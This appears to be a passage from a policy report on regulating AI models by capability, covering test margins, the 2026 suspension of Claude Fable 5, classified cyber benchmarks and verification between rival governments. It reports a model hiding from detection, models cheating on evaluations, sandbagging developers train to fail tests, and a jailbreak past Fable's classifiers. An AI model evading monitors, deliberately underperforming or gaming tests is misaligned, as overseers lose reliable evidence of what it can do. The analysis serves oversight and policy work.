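METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, which suggests that it would also notice more serious tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't show whether they have, since the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

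An inspector who finds an unidentified model on someone's server has no access to those systems, but does have the weights and can train the model briefly on tasks like those in the test. If its score jumps after a few examples, that would suggest that most of the ability was already there. It wouldn't prove that the earlier low score was deliberate, since s1's Qwen model improved in much the same way. Whether it was deliberate hardly matters for a possession limit, because anyone else with the weights could do the same training. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have the ability.

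### Safety margins and repeat tests

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a regulator doesn't need a perfect measurement, because it can set the pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous and test again when methods improve. Both measures reduce the problems above, but they also have drawbacks.

Suppose the danger begins at 50 percent on The Last Ones, and the regulator sets the threshold at 10 percent to allow for better harnesses and longer runs. Both Mythos Preview checkpoints would then meet the threshold, as they probably should. So would Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI judged that model significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent frontier models. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so the lower threshold would put everyone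 who had downloaded them in breach of the law.

A lower pass mark also makes it harder to prove a model safe. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of 31 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 10 percent would take 29 failures in a row.

A regulator has to guess how big the margin should be. Changing the harness multiplied Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by almost three. A larger token budget multiplied the horizon on AISI's hacking tasks by about seven. A regulator can use these figures as a guide, but they only cover improvements that people have already found.

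Repeat testing creates false alarms of its own if each test is small. Consider a model with a true success rate of 30 percent and a rule that bans any model that finishes at least five of ten attempts. It has a 15 percent chance of failing each test by luck. With a new test every three months, the chance that it fails at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48 percent

The regulator can avoid much of this by adding up the results of all tests that use the same model and method. When the method improves, the regulator has to start a new count.

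Testing 100 models four times a year, with 47 attempts per test at $200 each, would cost a manageable $3.8 million or so a year in computing. It would be harder to find skilled staff to improve the harness and replace each simulated network as it became too easy. Holders would also face uncertainty, since a hospital couldn't be sure that the model it installed this year would be legal next year. Retesting is also less useful once anyone can download the weights, so the best time to spend heavily on elicitation is before the developer publishes them.

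## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the classified cyber benchmark

In June 2026 the United States government twice tried to control AI models according to what they can do. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary testing scheme with a secret threshold. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

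### What the executive order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others.

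The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model any further. The order also contains no FLOP figure that developers could compare their plans with, as they could with the 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order.

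Participation is voluntary for developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order allows the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. Some summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. A developer that planned to release a model to partners on October 31 and to the public a month later could give the government access from October 1.

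The order includes no procedure for appealing a designation, and Section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". This might not matter much in a voluntary scheme, since a developer who disagreed could stay out, and Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

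But staying out has become riskier. In July, answering a House committee's questions about what the Bureau of Industry and Security had done to Anthropic, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler said companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Press accounts of the suspension's length range from two weeks to nearly three. Anthropic's posts and the Commerce Department's letters establish the dates.

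| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | Anthropic receives the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disables both models |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
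| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards because Anthropic meant it for organisations that defend computer systems.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

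Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over findings like this, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially halt.

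The government's supporters described the bypass as far more serious. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He attributed that work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department.

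If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the exploit wasn't evidence of unusual ability. However, the same bypass might have unlocked more of Fable's abilities than the demonstration showed. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The government could have responded by publishing the report or its own test results, but it has done neither.

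### Access to the service or transfer of the weights

The directive covered both, although nearly all of its practical effect was on access. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, without warning, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to take the models out of the United States, move them between foreign countries, pass them on within a foreign country, or release them to a foreign person inside the United States.

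The first three would apply to someone carrying the weights abroad on a disk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce also treated use through an API as a "release", so a Canadian typing a question into Fable counted as one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and it cut off everyone, including Americans. The 2025 export control on weights had not restricted API use.

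None of this limited Anthropic's possession of the models. The company didn't have to delete anything, and its American employees could legally keep using the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights alone wouldn't have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Such a control would have affected foreign employees who work directly on the models, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos two weeks later.

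### A legal basis that fits weights better than access

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named China and Russia in the letter. But the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

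The more difficult legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as the user receives no underlying technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the bureau already had that power.

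Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to Commerce, that access amounts to transfer because a foreign company could distil the model by sending it enough prompts. The essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a runnable program as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

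There is less doubt about weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". The Harvard essay likewise says that giving someone access to them is probably a release. So the government's authority is firmest over transfers of weights, and controlling those transfers is the closest it comes to limiting possession. But the same regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. That exemption would probably protect most open-weight models, leaving the regulations useful mainly for models that only a few people hold.

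Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The terms for restoring access

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to explain if the old safeguards were weak enough to justify the suspension.

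Lutnick's June 30 letter also relied on promises from Anthropic. DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

The underlying model was apparently no less capable on July 1 than on June 12. What had changed was the software around it and the relationship between the company and the government. This makes some sense for a service. At exactly 99 percent, a user who tried the technique a hundred times would get through at least once with a probability of:

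1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

That assumes each attempt is independent, but Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days and could notice the attempts and close the account. Nobody monitors a person who runs a stolen copy at home. The thief could also leave out the classifiers, which are separate systems, so anyone who has Fable's weights in effect has Mythos.

A possession limit must therefore depend on what the model can do without its safeguards, not on whether someone has found a jailbreak. There was little dispute about that capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A government that thought this ability too dangerous for private hands would already have had reason to limit possession on June 9, before anyone had bypassed the safeguards.

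Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The last two scores matter little when someone has the weights, because retraining a model to remove its safeguards is a well-known technique. The first would be useful in a possession limit, because it would help determine whether restricting a model would deny an attacker anything that existing tools don't already provide.

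Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that restricting the models would deny attackers less and less. It points out that GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack, and that two Chinese developers released strong open models around the time of the suspension. The GPT-5.5 comparison is weak evidence about Mythos 5 because it uses the early version of Mythos Preview. Even so, a government that restricts one model for an ability that several downloadable models share will inconvenience defenders without stopping many attackers.

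### What a secret test can catch

Commerce based the Fable directive on the Amazon report and an evaluation that outsiders couldn't see, not on the NSA's benchmark, whose development deadline was still seven weeks away. But both approaches depend on undisclosed findings about capability, and the June episode shows how that affects those subject to them.

Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat. People usually worry that developers will train a model to do well on a known test, but a developer facing a restriction would want it to do badly. Suppose a government bans models that break into at least half of 40 practice networks, and has published 20 of them. A company has a model that can break into 60 percent, and trains it to fail on those 20:

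(20 × 0) + (20 × 0.6) = 12 networks, or 30 percent

The model passes, but if all 40 networks are secret, the company can't target them, and the model breaks into about 24. The company could try to suppress hacking ability in general, but that would make the model worse at finding bugs in its customers' code. Secrecy also keeps solutions out of training data, where they would inflate the scores of harmless models. And an intelligence agency could build tasks from real, unfixed weaknesses that it couldn't responsibly publish.

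The benchmark's tasks may not stay secret for long. If officials test a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record what they send. Officials can avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but then they need a copy of the weights, which creates another place where a model the government considers dangerous could be stolen.

### What outsiders lose

Developers can't work out in advance whether a model will exceed a classified threshold, though they could for a compute threshold, so they may have to pay for the full training run to find out. The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask about models still in development, but it offers nothing similar to those who already hold a model. A university with a downloaded model couldn't run the classified test, and the order doesn't require the government to publish the names of the models it designates.

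Outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. On June 18 four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the finding was based on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated them all against one standard, and what would lead it to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place, and said the law didn't require one for this kind of letter.

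The suspicion of unequal treatment was hard to dispel because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had stopped using its products. Rozenshtein reports that the Defense Secretary celebrated the controls and that the government reportedly planned none for other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials may have had a sound technical reason for singling out Fable, but they could not demonstrate it without a published standard.

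Classifying the benchmark helps mostly because it hides the tasks, and much of the harm comes from hiding the threshold as well. Schools publish an exam's syllabus and pass mark but keep the questions secret. The NSA could similarly announce that the rule covers any model able to take over a defended company network in half of its attempts, state the token budget, and keep the test networks classified. One reason to hide the threshold too is that a developer who knows it is 50 percent might tune a model to score 45. Retesting the model after light additional training would catch some of that, and with a published threshold, developers and holders would at least know what the rule forbids.

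Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish such a standard under export category 0Y521 once it has identified the technical parameters that worry it. This existing category temporarily controls items not yet on the control list. Using it would replace a private letter to one company with a rule that every developer could read.

### Whether another government could accept the trigger

If the United States and China agreed to limit possession of models that fail the NSA's test, China would be letting a foreign intelligence agency decide which Chinese models were illegal, using tasks China couldn't see. The NSA could hardly share those tasks, because any based on unfixed weaknesses would reveal to China which weaknesses the NSA knew about. Neither government seems likely to accept such an arrangement from the other.

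American allies may not be much more willing. The European Commission responded to the June directive by warning that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users abroad and reports that the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls. These reactions followed a cut-off of less than three weeks, and the United States hadn't asked those countries to give up any of their own models.

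Each government could instead run its own secret test. Then they would have to settle disagreements without showing each other the evidence. If each test misclassifies one model in ten, and the errors are independent, the two will disagree on:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of models

For fifty models, that is nine disputes.

A government could partly remedy this by publishing a hash of its test before using it and releasing the tasks once it retires them. Others could then confirm that it had used the same test on every model and hadn't altered it after seeing the results. But they couldn't confirm this until the tasks were released, and tasks based on real weaknesses might have to stay secret for years. Rivals making an agreement would probably get more value from a test that both sides can inspect than from one that is slightly harder to cheat.

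### The draft bill of October 2026

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a statute with a transparent and fair process. On October 16, Politico reported that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill along these lines. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the bill represents proposals Anthropic had published earlier in the year. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the company gave Bloomberg a similar confirmation. The details below come from Politico's account.

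The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

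If Anthropic's description of the Amazon report is accurate, Fable would have stayed online, because routine vulnerabilities that less capable models can also find don't amount to an imminent billion-dollar risk. A judge might have suspended it if Sacks's description is accurate. Unlike in June, someone would have had to show the judge the evidence. It is unclear from Politico's account whether Commerce could still bypass the court by sending another export-control letter.

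"Imminent" is a poor trigger for a possession limit. A model stored on a disk poses no threat until someone runs it, so a court might find no imminent risk while there was still only one copy to control. If the developer then published the weights, the risk could become imminent just when suspending the developer's own use would no longer help. The reported thresholds also don't include a minimum probability of harm, so judges could disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack is enough.

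Anthropic's draft bill would override some state AI laws and regulate Anthropic itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, one of the act's two sponsors, had also signed the letter to Lutnick. Three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. When Anthropic's draft became public, Congress had passed no AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

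## Who runs the tests when the parties distrust each other

A capability threshold needs a tester whose results the other parties will accept. The tester could be the developer, a rival government, or an outside organisation acting for both sides. All three were testing models in 2026, with very different levels of access.

### Developers rating their own models

OpenAI decided in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

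On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It strengthened protection of Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

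Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two weaknesses that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

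This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software. But the threshold requires success against "many" systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes only a few targets and doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. The rating was a judgement based on test results, and another tester could have judged differently.

The August trigger, "cannot rule out", reverses the burden of proof, so restrictions apply until someone shows that the model is below the threshold. This makes a big difference when each model is tested only a few times. Of the four models tested ten times each on AISI's simulated company network, none was clearly above a 50 percent success rate, and only Kimi K3 was clearly below it. If 50 percent were the threshold, a "cannot rule out" rule would have covered every model except Kimi K3, while a rule that required proof of danger would have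 covered none.

The choice of trigger also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test. A developer gains from a short, careless test if doubt counts in its favour, but needs good evidence to get restrictions lifted if doubt counts against it. However, a hostile tester can nearly always find some doubt, so a "cannot rule out" standard makes more sense for a temporary hold on weights that only the developer has than for taking a model away from people who already use it.

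Anthropic had used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It added classifiers to block requests for such help and tightened security around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns helping expert teams make new and far more destructive ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model therefore needed protections like those Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4, but not the stronger ones CB-2 would require. No single score can determine whether a model has reached either threshold, because Anthropic has to judge how much the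 model's answers would help someone in a real laboratory.

Outsiders have more reason to believe the Astra rating than the CB-2 finding. The Critical rating delayed OpenAI's product and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Companies rarely invent reasons to delay or restrict their own products, although a reputation for hacking skill can also attract customers. A finding that a model is below a threshold lets the company avoid further restrictions, and is also harder to prove. A government that relied on developers' ratings would therefore learn a lot from reports that models had crossed a threshold, but much less from reports that they hadn't.

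### An American office testing Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined Fable's safeguards, also tests Chinese models. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The evaluation also covered prices, resistance to misuse, and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. How often a model repeats such narratives may matter to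 buyers, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous to possess.

CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro the following April and made the evaluation easier to assess. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the downloaded weights on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with models two months old.

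| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, software | CAISI, unpublished | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles | ARC Prize, unpublished | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | CAISI's selection from a university's challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
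| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use for exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model i solves task j is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales θ so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

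The eight-month figure depends on what CAISI chose to average. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but together these counted for only one fifth of the total. The single puzzle benchmark, on which V4 trailed by 17 points, counted for as much. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics could reasonably conclude that V4 was level with recent American models.

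V4 also did worst, relative to Opus 4.6, on the two benchmarks with unpublished tasks. CAISI would say that V4's public scores overstated its ability, because developers can tune models to tests they know. A Chinese official could suspect that the Americans picked private tests that suited American models. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on V4's published weights, but they can't check PortBench.

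The hacking result has another weakness as a basis for a possession limit. CAISI allowed each attempt about 1 million weighted tokens and estimated V4's 32 percent score from a subset of the tasks. Equal budgets make the comparison between models fairer, but AISI found that hacking success keeps rising far beyond that budget. The score therefore shows little about what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do with V4.

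### Why Beijing would distrust the results

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and restricted Fable. Announcing the evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap between the United States and China while CAISI showed a widening one.

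CAISI's findings haven't always favoured American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its results on hacking also roughly match those of its British partner, UK AISI. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a four-month-old American model, while UK AISI put it four to seven months behind. This agreement suggests the methods are sound, though the two institutes work together and China would hardly regard the British one as neutral.

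Beijing may worry more about how Washington uses the results, since Chinese developers could expect trouble whether their models scored high or low. Lutnick argued against Chinese models by citing a finding that they were weak. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued for action by citing a finding that a Chinese model was strong.

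China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the AI gap between the US and China at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That doesn't necessarily contradict a lag of several months, because a gap in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the tests are. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but were 39 points apart on its hacking benchmark.

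Better measurement might not settle the argument. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning. But neither a lag in months nor a gap in percentage points shows whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, because a model four months behind the best one can still be dangerous.

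Testers also face pressure to work faster. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish assessing it. Three days would be enough to run existing tests, but would leave little time to find better ways to draw out the model's capabilities or to investigate odd results.

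### Outside testers

An outside tester has less to gain from a particular score than the developer does, but depends on the developer for access. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that some evidence about a model's behaviour exists only in the developer's internal systems. METR's embedded role at Anthropic is a response to that kind of problem. Someone working inside a company can examine how it uses a model, read records of the model's behaviour, and question the staff who trained it.

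Anthropic can end the arrangement by withdrawing access, and it has an interest in which trade secrets the evaluator publishes. An embedded American evaluator would also do little to reassure China. To do that, the evaluation team would have to include people China trusted, and Anthropic would then be showing its most valuable work to a rival's representatives.

Governments have also tested models together. The international network of AI institutes, which first met in November 2024, includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results, even when allies tested the same published weights.

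In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on these tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of them on average.

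GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released with open weights in August, was easier to test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, judged it strong enough to build complete attacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they also quote CAISI's finding that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the model produced working exploits in 12 percent of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude Mythos. The article also reported that CAISI's parent agency put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

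Irregular, a private security firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. In separate tests, the firm told the model not to reproduce code from memory. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code still contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published another test, in which the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

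None of these testers is neutral between the United States and China, but Chinese researchers can download the same weights and challenge their results. This is an advantage over relying on one trusted tester, but it exists only because Zhipu published the weights, and a possession limit can do much less once weights are public.

### What each side would have to reveal

With a closed model, each side has something the other needs to see.

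| Secret | Who has it | Why the other side needs it | Danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | To test the model without safeguards and be sure it is the right model | The tester keeps a copy |
| Test tasks | Tester | To check that they measure a real danger | The developer trains the model to fail them |
| Elicitation methods | Both | To check that a low score doesn't come from weak effort | The other side gets more out of its own models |
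| Newly found weaknesses | Whoever ran the test | To confirm that an attack really worked | Someone uses them before anyone fixes them |

The United States can test China's models more easily than China can test American ones. CAISI can download many of China's best models and test them however it likes. Most leading American models are closed, and CAISI could test them with their outer safeguards off only because it had special access. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around the rules, so the tester might measure little more than how often Astra refuses.

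Proof of hacking ability is especially awkward to share. OpenAI could have convinced a sceptic by handing over the two new weaknesses Astra found, but the sceptic could then have attacked any computer running the affected software. OpenAI is instead reporting the weaknesses to the software's maintainers, and could publish the details once they are fixed. It could also publish a hash of the attack code before then, to prove later that it had the code on that date. None of this would prove that the model had worked without human help.

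### Sealed rooms and cryptographic proofs

One proposal is to test models in a sealed facility that both sides control. The developer would bring the weights, the tester would bring the tasks, and they would run the test on computers with no outside connection. Only an agreed result would leave the building, perhaps just whether the model scored above or below a set threshold. Both sides would then watch the storage devices being destroyed. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar idea, the information barrier, a device that measures a warhead's radiation and shows only whether it matches what the owner declared.

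A secure enclave does the same job with an isolated section of a chip, which keeps its contents encrypted and produces a signed record of the program it ran. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such methods, tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using the small 2019 model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret one. NIST has announced that CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined. The technique may work well between a company and its own government, but it is harder to use between rival countries because the chip's maker vouches for the signed record, and the leading maker, Nvidia, is American. China would have to trust that nobody had built in a way to copy the weights or fake the result.

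A cryptographic proof of the result would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed weights produced the stated answers while learning nothing else about them. Researchers have done this for small and medium-sized models. *zkLLM* (2024) takes up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. An attempt at a simulated company network can use 100 million tokens on a model many times larger, so proving such a test isn't practical yet.

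Even a perfect proof would establish only that a certain file got a certain score, not that the tester had drawn out the model's full ability or that the developer had committed the model it actually uses. A sealed room that released only a score would also make some mistakes harder to catch. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and discovered that it was cheating, which the score alone would have hidden. Testers therefore need to see the model's work, which may reveal the developer's methods as well as the tester's tasks.

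### Checking chips instead of models

A compute threshold avoids much of this because inspectors can check the chips rather than the finished model, so they wouldn't need hacking tasks or skill at elicitation. They would compare a developer's declared training run with records of which chips were used, for how long and how heavily. Koopmanschap and Barten list ways to check those records, including cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning part of the declared work.

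Chip records can also reveal secrets. An article in War on the Rocks points out that inspectors could use them to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which buildings do national security work, and how a laboratory organises its training. They could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. The article proposes designing the monitoring so that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country verify what information left the building. Whether this would work against a determined government "remains conjecture".

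The inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total. A country could train a model on chips missing from the records.

To enforce a possession limit, inspectors need records that date from the model's training and that they can link to the file they have found. This could work for new models if developers deposited fingerprints of their weights under supervision, but such deposits couldn't supply reliable records for models that people already have.

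### The 150-kiloton dispute

Rivals in arms control talks have interpreted the same evidence differently before. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

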